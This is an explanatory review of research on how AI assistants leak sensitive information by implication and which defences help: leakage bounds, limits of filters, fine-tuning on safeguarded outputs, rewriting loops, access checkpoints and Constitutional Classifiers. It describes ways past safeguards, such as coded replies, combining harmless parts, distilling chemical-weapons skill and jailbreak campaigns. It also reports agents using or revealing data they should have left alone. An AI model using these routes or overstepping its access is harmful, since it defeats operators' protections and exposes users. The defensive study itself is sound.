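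Checking every possible set of questions is impractical, so the researchers also show how limiting each answer separately limits the total leak. If no single answer leaks more than ε on average, k answers together leak at most kε on average, plus a term for the dependence between them. That term covers cases such as a coded message in one reply and its key in another, which reveal the message only when combined. It is zero if, for instance, every reply follows directly from one fixed fact. Even then, the limit applies only to averages, so a particular conversation can leak more than its answers would separately, as the customer's did.

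The 2024 version also describes a mechanism that would meet the condition, based on *randomised response*, a technique that survey researchers use to protect the people they question. The system gives the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something safe, such as a blank reply. The probability is

t = min(ε / L, 1),

where L is the most that any single answer could leak, on average, to any of the readers. Suppose L is 3 bits and the operator sets ε at 0.3 bits. Then t is 0.1, and nine out of ten replies are blank. Since a blank reply is useless to honest users, they get only a tenth of the benefit they would have had. If six answers together must stay within the same 0.3 bits, t falls to 1 in 60.

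Users can also repeat a question. With t at 0.1, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one real answer, so the operator has to set the limit based on how many times a user might ask. Blank replies, like vague ones, can also signal a sensitive topic.

The paper also proves a limit on how useful any defence of this kind can be. Honest users can learn a lot only if what they want to know is different enough from the harmful answer, or if the replies make attackers more confident of something harmless. A customer who asks whether the assistant can close their own account wants exactly the fact that the company is hiding, so no mechanism can satisfy both the customer and the company. An operator would also find it very hard to calculate L for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. The condition is therefore more useful for defining the goal than as something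 an operator could install today.

### Why a filter cannot verify every meaning

Some of the same researchers had already argued in *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) that filters could not fully solve the problem. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) developed the argument further.

Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computation. According to the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Harmfulness is a property that only some programs have, and language models write programs, so no filter can judge all their outputs correctly.

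In the second argument, a model can encode its replies in a code that the user knows but the filter doesn't. Any innocent text might then stand for a forbidden one. If the filter has to treat an encoded text the same way as the text it stands for, it can be consistent only by allowing every text or blocking every text.

The third problem is that a user can collect harmless parts in separate conversations, or even from different models, and combine them elsewhere. A filter applied to one part cannot detect what the user intends to do with it.

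These worst-case arguments don't show that filters are useless in practice. The 2023 paper acknowledges that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The 2024 paper adds that attackers may not reliably find the cases a filter gets wrong. The proof about codes assumes the user has a code that pairs forbidden texts with permitted ones, but real users don't usually know the forbidden text in advance. Someone who combines harmless parts also has to know how they fit together. For example, a model that will type any letter of the alphabet supplies all the parts of every forbidden text, but only a person who already knows the text could assemble it.

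The same theorem applies to antivirus programs, and people still have good reason to run them. An operator choosing a filter needs to know how many harmful outputs it misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. The theorem gives neither figure, so the operator has to test for them. Those tests should cover more than the wording of outputs. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) reconstructed up to 82% of the four-digit secrets in one model's prompt from statistical patterns in its answers to unrelated, harmless requests.

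### Training a model on harmless answers

A reader can also use harmless answers to acquire a general skill rather than the answer to one question. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained open models on harmless chemistry answers from a frontier model, one of the most capable available, and then tested them on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. The open models had already been altered not to refuse such tasks, so any improvement came from greater skill rather than fewer refusals.

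The researchers measured how much of the gap between the open model and the frontier model the training closed:

gap recovered = (trained model − original model) / (frontier model − original model),

where each term is a score for the quality of the written responses. Llama 3.3 70B, the model that improved most, recovered 38.8% of the gap, and the smallest model recovered 24.7%. When Llama 3.3 70B learned from a newer frontier model, it recovered 71.1% of the gap to the older one.

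Several controls make other explanations less likely. Training on chemistry textbooks produced a change of −4.6%, and training on textbook passages arranged as questions and answers produced −1.7%, indistinguishable from zero. Training the open models on their own answers did little or made them worse. The researchers also controlled response length, because graders tend to favour longer responses. Similarly styled answers on less closely related subjects helped much less. Biology recovered 16.9% and inorganic chemistry 11.2%, compared with 33.7% for the closest harmless subject in the same experiment.

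Training on openly harmful answers recovered 50.9%. Safeguards that withheld those answers therefore reduced the gain by about a third, but the newer model's harmless answers helped more than the older model's harmful ones.

A language model graded the responses. On 120 pairs, it agreed with human experts 88% of the time about which response was better, but in a separate test it caught only about half of the mistakes the researchers had inserted. Nobody tried to carry out the procedures, so the percentages describe what the models wrote, not what a person could have done with it.

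The training answers were detailed, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much vague answers would transfer. It does show a limit to what an operator can achieve by changing the wording. The researchers had filtered the most hazardous chemicals out of the training questions, so the answers contained no obviously sensitive detail for an operator to make vaguer. An operator could have reduced the transfer only by giving worse answers to ordinary chemistry questions or by restricting who could ask them in bulk.

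### How much the answers add to public knowledge

Much of what a reader can assemble from harmless answers is already public or known to the reader, and an evaluator who ignores this will blame the assistant for things it did not reveal.

A fair test therefore compares readers who have the answers with similar readers who have everything except the answers:

added leakage = log₂[(chance with answers and other sources) / (chance with other sources alone)].

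Suppose a web search could have raised the customer's chance of guessing correctly from 1 in 64 to 1 in 4. The three answers then add 2 bits instead of 6.

By this standard, the WMDP experiment has a weak baseline. The reader's first probabilities came from the small model alone, without a search engine or a chance to work through its own smaller questions. The small model might have made some of the measured gain with that help instead of the larger model's. Kaunismaa and colleagues' textbooks are a better baseline, but they covered only school and undergraduate chemistry, and more specialised public sources might have helped the open models more.

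Experiments with people can use a more realistic baseline. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), two groups of novices worked in a laboratory over eight weeks. Both could use the internet, but only one could use language models. The researchers blocked all known AI tools for the control group, including AI summaries in search results. Otherwise, that group would have received some of the same help.

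Public information can also be hard to find and use. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with internet access alone answered about 5% of questions correctly, while those who also had language models answered over 17% correctly. That is an added leakage of about 1.8 bits. But on one set of long virology tasks, the models made no clear difference. The study measured the effect of everything the models told the participants, so it can't show how much of the gain came from answers that were harmless on their own.

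Evaluators also have to decide whether "other sources" should include other companies' models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can help show what it adds, but warns that total risk could grow rapidly if developers always used existing models as the baseline. For example, if ten successive releases each added half a bit to what the previous one offered, no single release would look alarming, but together they would add 5 bits and make a correct guess 32 times as likely. A developer can avoid this by also comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as a reader who has only a search engine.

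## Rewriting text against a simulated reader

Before releasing a description, an operator can test whether it is vague enough by having a language model try to work out the sensitive element. If this simulated reader succeeds, another model rewrites the passages that revealed the element, and the reader tries again. In one experiment with invented companies, true but less specific statements hid every planted fact that four language models had found. But each fact appeared in only one place, and a fact with several sources is much harder to hide.

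### How the loop works

Suppose a customer asks what the assistant can do, and it drafts this reply: "I can change your customer record. The change is permanent, so download your invoices first." The simulated reader receives the draft and the list of 64 possible functions. It gives account closing a 90% chance and cites the invoice advice as the clue, since customers would need to save their invoices only if they were about to lose access.

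An editing model removes the advice about invoices. The reader now assigns a 50% chance each to closing an account and merging duplicate entries, citing the word "permanent". The editor changes the reply again to "I can change your customer record, and I'll explain each change before I make it." All eight record-changing functions fit this description, so the reader's best guess has a 1 in 8 chance of being right. If the operator has set a limit of 1 in 5, the loop stops.

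The final reply still leaks 3 bits. It also no longer includes the warning for honest customers to save their invoices, so the assistant has to give that warning later, before it closes an account.

*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes an early form of this loop, called adversarial anonymisation. The reader tries to infer traits such as age, sex and location from a person's online comments. The reader and the rewriting model are both given only the latest version of the text, so the reader works from what a stranger would see. The loop ends when the reader can't infer any of the chosen traits, or after a fixed number of rounds. Three rounds cut the reader's accuracy from 66.3% to 45.3%.

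Later versions give the editor more information. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) has the reader explain its reasoning step by step and list the revealing words. In *GRASP* (2026), a single model learns to rewrite the text, attack it and judge whether the result is still useful.

### Three systems compared

Three systems from 2026 apply the idea to different kinds of text. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents AURA, which edits interview transcripts. *Beyond Refusal* (Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues, 2026) presents SemSIEdit, which edits a model's own answers. Grötzner and Tippe's privacy gateway edits prompts before a company sends them to an outside model.

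| | AURA | SemSIEdit | Privacy gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 53 real interviews that a search agent had already linked to a person | Answers by 13 models to questions that invite sensitive statements | 127 prompts, some with trade secrets |
| Rewriting rule | Mask revealing passages, write several replacements, keep the safest | Mark sensitive statements and rewrite them, for a few rounds at most | Delete, substitute, generalise or redact until at least five people or things fit |
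| Reader tested | Three models with web search | A model that judges whether statements are sensitive | A model that estimates how many people or things fit, checked by experts |
| Gain | 0 to 7 speakers identified, against 10 to 12 with the 2024 loop | Answers with sensitive content fell from 78% to 51%, or 34.6% less | Neutralised 89.9% of trade secrets implied by context, against 3.1% for pattern matching |
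| Loss of usefulness | Kept 72% to 76% of the useful content, against 66% with the 2024 loop | Quality score fell from 6.04 to 5.45 out of 10, or 9.8% | 18% of the resulting answers were severely worse and 15% moderately worse |

The gains measure different things, so they don't rank the systems. Only the AURA test counted how often a reader found the hidden answer.

Li and colleagues wanted to resist readers with search engines, but using such a reader in every round would cost too much. AURA uses one only at the start, to list details that might identify this particular speaker, in addition to eight standard traits such as age and occupation. It then runs Staab and colleagues' loop with a reader that can't search, and finds the passages that changed from the original. A model writes several sets of replacements for those passages, and AURA keeps the set that reveals least.

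Most of the gain in privacy came from the longer list of details. When AURA looked only for the eight standard traits and used the same underlying model as the 2024 loop, the test readers identified about as many speakers, 10.7 on average compared with 11. AURA kept more of the useful content, 72.7% compared with 66.3%, although the true advantage could be from almost nothing to 12.7 percentage points. A simulated reader therefore mainly protects the details it is asked to guess. An operator who asks it only to name the hidden tool may not notice that a reply reveals the tool's permissions.

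Among the alternatives in the same test, standard name-masking software kept 95.6% of the content but left 26 to 40 of the 53 speakers identifiable. Word-level differential privacy at its strictest setting left no speakers identifiable, but it also removed all the useful content.

Most of SemSIEdit's 34.6% reduction in answers with sensitive content came before any rewriting. Suleymanov and colleagues first told each model to avoid unverified claims and sensitive details, which alone cut the share of such answers from 78% to 55%. The rounds of rewriting then lowered it only to 51%. Rewriting helped GPT-5 more, reducing its share from 37% to 28%. GPT-5 also tended to add context and explanation, whereas Llama 3.3 70B mostly deleted text, shortening its answers from 1,479 characters to 394 on average.

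Suleymanov and colleagues use "leakage" to mean statements that their evaluator classifies as private, damaging to someone's reputation or dangerously wrong. The evaluator isn't used to guess a hidden fact, so an answer could pass this check and still let a reader infer something sensitive from several harmless statements.

### When the useful detail is the sensitive one

Grötzner and Tippe's gateway first deletes sensitive details that the task doesn't need. It then replaces some names with consistent fictional ones, generalises details that could still identify someone, and redacts whatever remains too specific. Finally, it checks the whole text again, because details that are safe separately may identify someone together. An assistant describing itself truthfully could not replace real names with fictional ones.

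Reviewers compared the outside model's answers to the original prompts with its answers to the edited ones. Overall, the gateway harmed the answers less than pattern matching, which made 22% of them severely worse. But on 25 invented prompts full of personal and company details, the gateway made 28% of the answers severely worse, compared with 16% for pattern matching.

In one of these prompts, a user can't activate a program called PhotoMaster Pro X and gives the error code ACT_005. The gateway changed the program's name to "ImageEditor Ultimate" but kept the code. Since the code belongs to the original program, the outside model could offer only generic advice. Grötzner and Tippe call this the *semantic coupling limit*. When a good answer depends on an exact pair of details, hiding one makes the other useless. They conclude that strong privacy and high usefulness can't both be achieved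 in such technical cases.

The example doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the name of a commercial program may not have needed hiding. The gateway had already removed the user's licence key, and Grötzner and Tippe describe the failure as an error of prioritisation. But the limit does apply when the answer depends on a detail that must stay secret, such as an error code in an unreleased product. It applies equally when an honest customer asks whether the assistant can close accounts.

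### When the simulated reader is wrong

A simulated reader may report leaks that don't exist. In *Look Twice before You Leap*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran the 2024 loop with small local models so that users would not have to send private text to an outside company. The reader kept reporting *ghost leaks*, their term for inferences that were made up or hardly mattered. The editor kept removing text to prevent these inferences, until an expressive personal story had become an empty summary.

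Duan and colleagues propose judging each round by its price:

price = usefulness lost / reduction in the reader's success rate.

Suppose one round reduces usefulness by 4 points and lowers the reader's success rate from 60% to 40%. That is a loss of 0.2 points of usefulness for each percentage point. If a later round also reduces usefulness by 4 points but lowers the rate only from 21% to 20%, the loss is 4 points for each percentage point, and the operator should probably have stopped. Small models judge such fine differences badly, so Duan and colleagues have an arbitrator model check each inference instead of calculating this ratio during editing. The loop ends when no credible inferences remain.

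A reader that misses real leaks is more dangerous, because the loop stops too early. Grötzner and Tippe tried three small models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, and found that none could make the inferences the gateway needs. Training may solve this. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers* (2025) reports that 8-billion-parameter models trained for the task balanced privacy and usefulness about as well as GPT-4.

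### Separating leaks from lucky guesses

A reader can also give the right answer without learning it from the text. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, separates the share of questions that a reader answers correctly into three quantities:

share correct = L × R + G.

L is the share of questions that the text answers, directly or by implication. R is the share of those questions that the reader gets right, which measures its reading skill. G is the share of all questions that the reader gets right by luck, with no support from the text. Al Ameen calls L the leakage rate, though it is a share of questions rather than a number of bits.

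Suppose a text contains the answers to 30 out of 100 questions. A reader gets 80% of those right (24) and correctly guesses 20% of the other 70 (14), for a score of 38%. The operator then rewrites the text so that it contains only 10 of the answers. The reader now gets 8 of those right and correctly guesses 18 of the other 90, for a score of 26%. The score has fallen by only about a third, although the text contains two-thirds fewer answers.

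Guessing had a large effect in Al Ameen's tests, which asked 128 questions about each of 16 invented firms. Always guessing the most common answer got 479 of the 1,842 answers that Al Ameen could check right, or 26%. Many of these were "no" to questions such as whether the firm was about to be bought. Firms don't normally announce that nobody is buying them, so a correct "no" was not a leak. With 16 invented people, the same kind of guessing was right 53% of the time. Part of the 45.3% accuracy that remained after Staab and colleagues' three rounds may therefore also be guesswork, which rewriting can't prevent.

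The formula also shows why a low score can be falsely reassuring. R is low when the reader is poor, even if the text gives away many answers. Al Ameen's test had 128 questions, 56 of which none of the six readers ever answered correctly. A better reader might still find some of those answers in the same documents.

### The best case for generalisation

Al Ameen planted 235 plainly stated facts in short news articles about the invented firms in order to know exactly what the text revealed. The simulated reader was a program that combined rules with a small neural network and recorded the evidence for each answer. It found 188 of the facts, which became the secrets to hide.

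Al Ameen compared three defences. The main one made each statement less specific but kept it true. For example, an article that said the board of directors had the final say on major decisions now said that "senior governance" did. The alternatives were to delete the sentence or to leave it alone and add neutral true sentences around it. Four language models then read all the documents:

| Defence | Characters changed | Found by Gemma 4 | Found by Llama 3.1 | Found by Gemini 3.8 Flash | Found by Mistral Medium 3.5 |
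|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 114 | 134 | 126 | 158 |
| Less specific statements | 12,612 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion | 21,111 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Added sentences | 10,252 | 119 | 147 | 134 | 162 |

After generalisation, Llama found only one fact, which it had missed before, so generalisation hid everything that each model had originally found. It changed 40% fewer characters than deletion and left a true statement where deletion left a gap that readers might notice. It also affected three of the program's answers to other questions, compared with eight for deletion.

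The program deleted two of the 188 facts because a mistake in one of its rules falsely flagged them as still detectable after the rewriting. Adding sentences hid nothing from the program, and the small changes in the models' scores were ordinary variation between runs.

The defence partly failed in one case, where the secret was a firm's hiring capability. It made the statement about that capability less specific but left another true sentence unchanged, and the models used that sentence to estimate the hidden answer. The table doesn't show this, probably because an estimate didn't count as a match.

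For example, a firm might change "we can hire 42 engineers a quarter" to "we can hire quickly", but leave in a sentence saying that its six recruiters each fill about seven engineering posts a quarter. A reader can multiply the two numbers and get about 42. The advice in the assistant's first draft to download invoices worked the same way. So an editor has to check the surrounding text as well as the sentence that states the secret.

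### Why every independent source matters

Each of the 188 facts had only one source, but many real facts have more. Staab and colleagues give the example of someone who writes that they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are now 25. Removing "25" doesn't hide their age, because a reader can calculate it from the iPhone's release date and the date of the comment. Removing only the iPhone sentence doesn't hide it either, because "25" is still in the text.

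Suppose the company's website reveals the account-closing tool in two ways. A help page says that the assistant can close accounts. Separately, a news page says that the assistant now handles form C7, and a list of forms says that C7 is for closing an account. Without these pages, a customer would have eight candidates:

| Pages made less specific | Functions that still fit | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
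| None | 1 | 3 bits |
| Help page | 1 | 3 bits |
| News page | 1 | 3 bits |
| Help page and news page | 8 | 0 bits |
| Help page and list of forms | 8 | 0 bits |

Editing only one source would leave a route to the answer open, so the company has to change the help page and either the news page or the list of forms. Computer scientists call such a selection a *hitting set* because it includes at least one source from every route. Customers need the list to find the right form, so the company should change the news page to say that the assistant now handles more requests.

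This is also a reason to test the text again after each rewrite. In the first round, the simulated reader may cite only the help page, because that page answers the question outright. It might mention form C7 only after the help page has changed, so a loop limited to one round would leave the second route open. If a former customer has posted on a public forum about closing an account by chat, the company can't break that route.

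Al Ameen tested this with the 16 invented people. Two separate records stated how many children each person had and which email provider they used, for a total of 32 facts. Deleting one of the two records left all 32 facts recoverable. Deleting enough to break every known route left none that the program could read, although always guessing the most common answer would have been right for 22 of them.

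### How far the results carry over

Al Ameen did not test the four language models on facts with several sources, and describes the complete success with single sources as expected, because the case was easy. The firms were invented, and templates produced the articles from the correct answers. When another model restated the same facts in more natural prose, the unchanged program found only 38 of the 233 facts that an independent check had confirmed, and a later version found 64. On a real company's website, the program would probably miss many of the sentences that needed rewriting.

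The readers in the main experiment were also fairly weak. Even with nothing hidden, Gemma 4 found only 114 of the 188 facts, and none of the four readers was among the strongest models available in late 2026. A better reader might infer more from the surrounding text. Li and colleagues warn that stronger models could expose risks that their tests missed, and recommend testing a text against several readers before release.

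At least one of those readers should have played no part in the rewriting. In another experiment, Al Ameen deleted about 1% of the invented people's activity records to hide when they usually woke up and went to sleep. The program that guided the deletions then got 13 of 32 answers right, down from 21. A program that used a different method got 15 right, down from 16, because the deletions had removed what the first program relied on but not the pattern itself.

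The four language models had no indication that someone had edited the documents. A suspicious reader might ask why an article refers to "senior governance" when most articles would name the board. Al Ameen cites Luckin Coffee, a retailer whose sales investors estimated from its consecutive order numbers. The company began to skip numbers, but investigators noticed by counting the orders placed over a set time.

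Some evidence suggests that less conspicuous edits are harder to reverse. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a small trial in which a model tried to recover values that software had removed from 100 messages. The model recovered none when the software had replaced the values with realistic substitutes, and 1.53% when it had left visible placeholders. A less specific statement is also less conspicuous than a placeholder, and unlike a substitute it is true. But anyone who saved the original page can compare it with the new one and see which statements the company made vaguer.

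## Safeguards beyond the wording

A customer can find out whether the assistant can close accounts by asking it to close one, however carefully the company has worded the assistant's replies. But that knowledge is almost useless to an attacker if the software takes the account number from the customer's login instead of the conversation, because the assistant can then close only the account of the person it is talking to. Other safeguards change what the model learned in training, judge a whole conversation instead of one answer, or give fuller answers to people whose identity the company has checked. Each of these misses something, and most also make the assistant less useful to honest users.

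### Keeping secrets out of reach

An assistant can't reveal a password it has never received. The account-closing tool may need a password for the customer database, but the surrounding software can add it after the model has written the call, so the password never appears in the prompt. This takes some engineering but doesn't affect users. The tool's description has to stay in the prompt, though, because the model needs it to call the tool.

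Operators can go further by applying *least privilege*, the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, describe an agent that should summarise the issues in one engineering project but has a credential that can read many. They built a checkpoint between the agent and the systems it uses. The checkpoint can refuse a call, hold it for approval or narrow it to the right project, and it removes any records and fields the agent shouldn't see from the results. The owner of the data sets the maximum access, and whoever builds the agent can only reduce it. They add that hiding a tool from the agent's list is not enough, because the agent may still be able to call it.

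They tested the checkpoint on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track tasks and support requests. A run counted as a failure if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden action went through. The checkpoint reduced failures from 57.6% of runs to 0.2%, but it also reduced the share of runs in which the agent fulfilled the request from 79.1% to 60.9%. Without the checkpoint, some agents had succeeded only by using or revealing data that they should have left alone. The checkpoint raised the share of requests fulfilled safely by about 22 percentage points, although the true gain could be anywhere from 9.5 to 35.2 points.

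The checkpoint controls what the agent can read, but not what the agent or its user can infer from it. In four of the remaining failures, the answer contained an exact protected value that the agent had never received, so the agent must have reconstructed it from other information. In another run, the number of records left after filtering revealed a hidden fact. Suppose a filter hides every customer who has complained, and a request for 20 named customers returns 19 records. Anyone who compares the two lists can tell who complained.

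### Sending outside tools only what they need

Some tools belong to other companies, which can read whatever the assistant sends them. Suppose a customer who is closing an account has to return a router, and the assistant books a courier. The courier needs only an address and a time, but the assistant also fills in the booking form's notes field with the customer's reason for leaving, a divorce. The courier collects the router as planned, but the courier company now knows about the divorce, which it didn't need to know.

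*ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) calls the alternative *minimum-necessary disclosure*. The software treats each tool call as a draft and checks where each value came from, whether the task needs it, and whether the receiver is appropriate. Fixed rules then determine whether the software sends the value, asks the user or removes it. For example, it would send an address that the customer typed for this booking, might ask before sending a phone number from a stored profile, and would keep the divorce out of the courier's form.

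Fu and Fu tested four models on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. Without protection, the agents silently sent 84% of the values they should have withheld or asked about in standard tasks, and 76% in high-risk tasks, which had stricter limits on who could receive what. ArguShield lowered these figures to 9% and 6%, and the agents still completed 97% of the tasks when a simulated user approved every permission request. On 26 third-party tool servers, the share sent silently fell from 84% to 3%.

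A privacy instruction in the prompt reduced disclosure even further, to under 4%. But the agents then completed only about 75% of the standard tasks and 69% of the high-risk ones, because they also withheld values that the tools needed. Instructions are also less dependable when the prompt contains reasons to disclose. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Claws in Plain Sight* that the strictest privacy instructions reduced disclosure in such cases from 66.7% of sessions to 26.7%. Two of the five model configurations they tested disclosed nothing under those instructions, while the other three still disclosed information in 8 of their 18 sessions combined.

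ArguShield's main drawback is that it interrupts the user. It asked about roughly 20% of the values, so a form with ten fields would produce about two questions. Many of these questions may be unnecessary, because approving only the first one in each task led to as many completed tasks as approving them all. Of ArguShield's mistakes, 43% withheld too much, 39% were needless questions and 18% released too much, so most affected the user's convenience more than their privacy. Testing with a simulated user can't show whether real users would tire of the questions and approve everything.

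Fu and Fu's system, ArguShield, does not cover the assistant's final answers, its memory, or inferences from several tools' combined outputs. It could keep the divorce out of the courier's form, but it would not stop the assistant from mentioning the divorce in a reply.

### Removing hazardous material from training data

A model may already know a dangerous technique, and restricting its tools doesn't remove that knowledge. Developers can try to prevent the model from learning the technique by filtering the text used for pretraining, the long first stage of training. In principle, a model that has never learned a mechanism can't reveal it, even vaguely. This safeguard also remains in place when a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, whereas anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without an external filter.

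*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering the data took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. In models with 6.9 billion parameters, it suppressed knowledge related to biological threats about as well as existing safeguards added after training. However, the models could still use hazardous information in the prompt. This is a serious gap for an assistant with a search engine, because it can retrieve the missing material.

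Filtering training data also removes useful knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so it filters individual tokens instead of discarding whole documents. It also points out that early language models sometimes knew things, such as basic French, that seemed to be absent from their training data. A few overlooked passages may therefore be enough to teach a model something.

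Someone could also restore the missing knowledge by training the published model further. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report in *DETER* that filtering the training text resists this better than unlearning does, and they tried to make the removal more durable still. They alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that deliberately made the model worse at predicting medical text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but it also illustrates a drawback of removal, since a model that knows less medicine is less useful to doctors.

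Developers of biological models have relied on filtering too. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that, in tests on language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering weakened the unwanted ability more in larger models. But nobody had tested how well the effects of filtering withstand further training in biological models, so the results for language models may not carry over.

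*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains why filtering hazardous documents out of training data does not guarantee that a model will resist tampering. Even if a developer removes every hazardous document, the safe ones may teach skills that support the hazardous task. Similarly, Kaunismaa and colleagues found that harmless chemistry answers improved models' performance on tasks related to chemical weapons. How quickly a model relearns a subject also depends on how its weights are arranged. When the researchers rearranged the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models without changing their answers, the apparent advantage of filtering could disappear or reverse. Part of the measured resistance may therefore have had little to do with the missing information.

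### Judging an answer together with the question

A classifier has to read the user's earlier questions as well as the assistant's answers to recognise that "it works on one record at a time" is the last step in identifying the account-closing tool. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers apply this principle to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed. For example, the model may help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons.

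The first version of Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for the user's prompts and another for the model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also required 23.7% more computation and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. Further testing showed that separate classifiers could miss harm that was apparent only from the question and answer together.

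Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore had one classifier judge the answer in the context of the conversation. This was more robust but raised the cost of the safeguards by half, so they added a much cheaper first stage. A *probe* uses the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes, and turns them into a score for how likely the exchange is to be harmful. The probe checks everything, and if the score is high enough, the software passes the exchange to the larger classifier. It then combines the two scores:

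final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the final score exceeds a threshold, the software stops the answer.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on a month of real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the next stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic puts the extra computation at roughly 1%. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals from the original system's 0.38%, but the paper gives a rate of only 0.073% for its own version of that system, so the improvement on similar traffic was probably much smaller.

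Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to get past the system. They found one serious vulnerability, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. The older system had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce only about four, and one case is too few to give a precise rate for the newer system. The three newer designs tested had eight serious vulnerabilities between them in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate. This is stronger evidence that judging the whole exchange helps.

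These tests provide little evidence about vague answers. An answer counted as harmful only if it met at least half as many of the graders' criteria as an answer from an unprotected model. A high-level answer that revealed the mechanism but few details could fall below this threshold, much like the general answers in Uppaal and colleagues' benchmark. A classifier trained and tested on detailed answers may let such an answer through.

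One refusal in 2,000 is a small burden on average, but the refusals may be unevenly spread. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so a chemist probably encounters more refusals than a novelist. Software also has to examine every conversation, including those about people's health or work. That is less intrusive if no person sees the text and the software keeps only what it flags.

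### Following a user across conversations

A classifier that reads one conversation can't connect it with another. Suppose the customer from the earlier example asks on Monday what the assistant's tool does, on Wednesday whether people can undo the change, and on Friday how many records it affects. The company could keep a running total of the information leaked to each account, a rough version of the information censorship that Glukhov and colleagues proposed. If the limit were 4 bits, the assistant could give Monday's answer, which leaks 3 bits, but not Wednesday's, which would raise the total to 5. If the customer asked Friday's question from a separate account, the company would record only 0.4 bits there, unless it had linked the two accounts.

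Linking accounts is harder than reading a conversation because the evidence is indirect. Accounts that share a payment card or a device may belong to one person, or to different people in a family or an office. Heavy use is also ambiguous. Someone who sends thousands of chemistry questions might be collecting answers to train another model, or might run a tutoring service.

Millstone and colleagues recognise the same problem with agents, whose individually acceptable actions can add up to something unacceptable. They note that rules about a series of actions require a trustworthy record of events in the right order. Their evaluation did not cover these rules, so it doesn't show how well this kind of tracking works.

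False alarms are a greater problem here because attackers are rare. Suppose a service has a million accounts, ten of which belong to attackers, and a monitor flags 80% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag eight attackers and about 1,000 honest users, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged accounts would belong to an attacker. Closing every flagged account would be unfair. The company could instead have a person review each case, or limit those accounts to less specific answers until they are reviewed.

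Tracking also requires the company to keep records that it might otherwise delete. Zaman and Garimella's study showed how much a chat history reveals about a person even when it contains no direct statements about them, so a stolen archive could do more harm than the questions it helped to detect. The company can reduce this risk by storing totals instead of messages and deleting the totals after a fixed time. But a reviewer who has only a total would find it harder to tell whether a flagged user is innocent.

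### Fuller answers for verified users

In Dwork's comparison with encryption, vague wording gives honest readers no key that attackers lack. Checking a user's identity provides something like such a key. For example, the company's assistant could tell a logged-in customer exactly how to close their own account and give everyone else only a general description.

AI developers have begun to limit access to dangerous capabilities according to who is asking. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and that the company would initially limit the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. As with OpenAI's fuller biology answers for vetted researchers, two people can then receive different answers to the same request,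 which would not be possible if the model judged only the text.

Verification shows who someone is, but not what they will do with an answer. A trusted tester could misuse it, pass it on or lose control of their account. Once someone has an answer, the developer can't take it back. Axios reports OpenAI's decision, but not how much misuse the restriction prevents.

The burden falls on people who do legitimate work but have weak credentials. An independent security researcher may have no institution to vouch for them, while a university laboratory can easily prove what it does. Applicants also have to disclose their identity and often their purpose, which could be sensitive if, for instance, a company is investigating a flaw in its own unreleased product. An application that takes weeks is also little help to someone who needs an answer today.

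### Proposals for limiting self-description

Verified access would do little for an assistant's descriptions of its own safeguards, because most users have no need for the details. Schwarz, who showed how readily models write plausible accounts of safety systems, proposes four remedies:

- The operator forbids the model to discuss the specifics of its safety layers, its tuning or its internal prompts.
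- A disclosure budget limits how much architectural detail each turn may contain, and software removes any categories of filter that are not on an approved list.
- A detector looks for questions about the model's constraints and switches to a template that acknowledges the constraints without describing them.
- A trusted part of the system writes any summary that the operator wants to allow, and the language model has no role in composing it.

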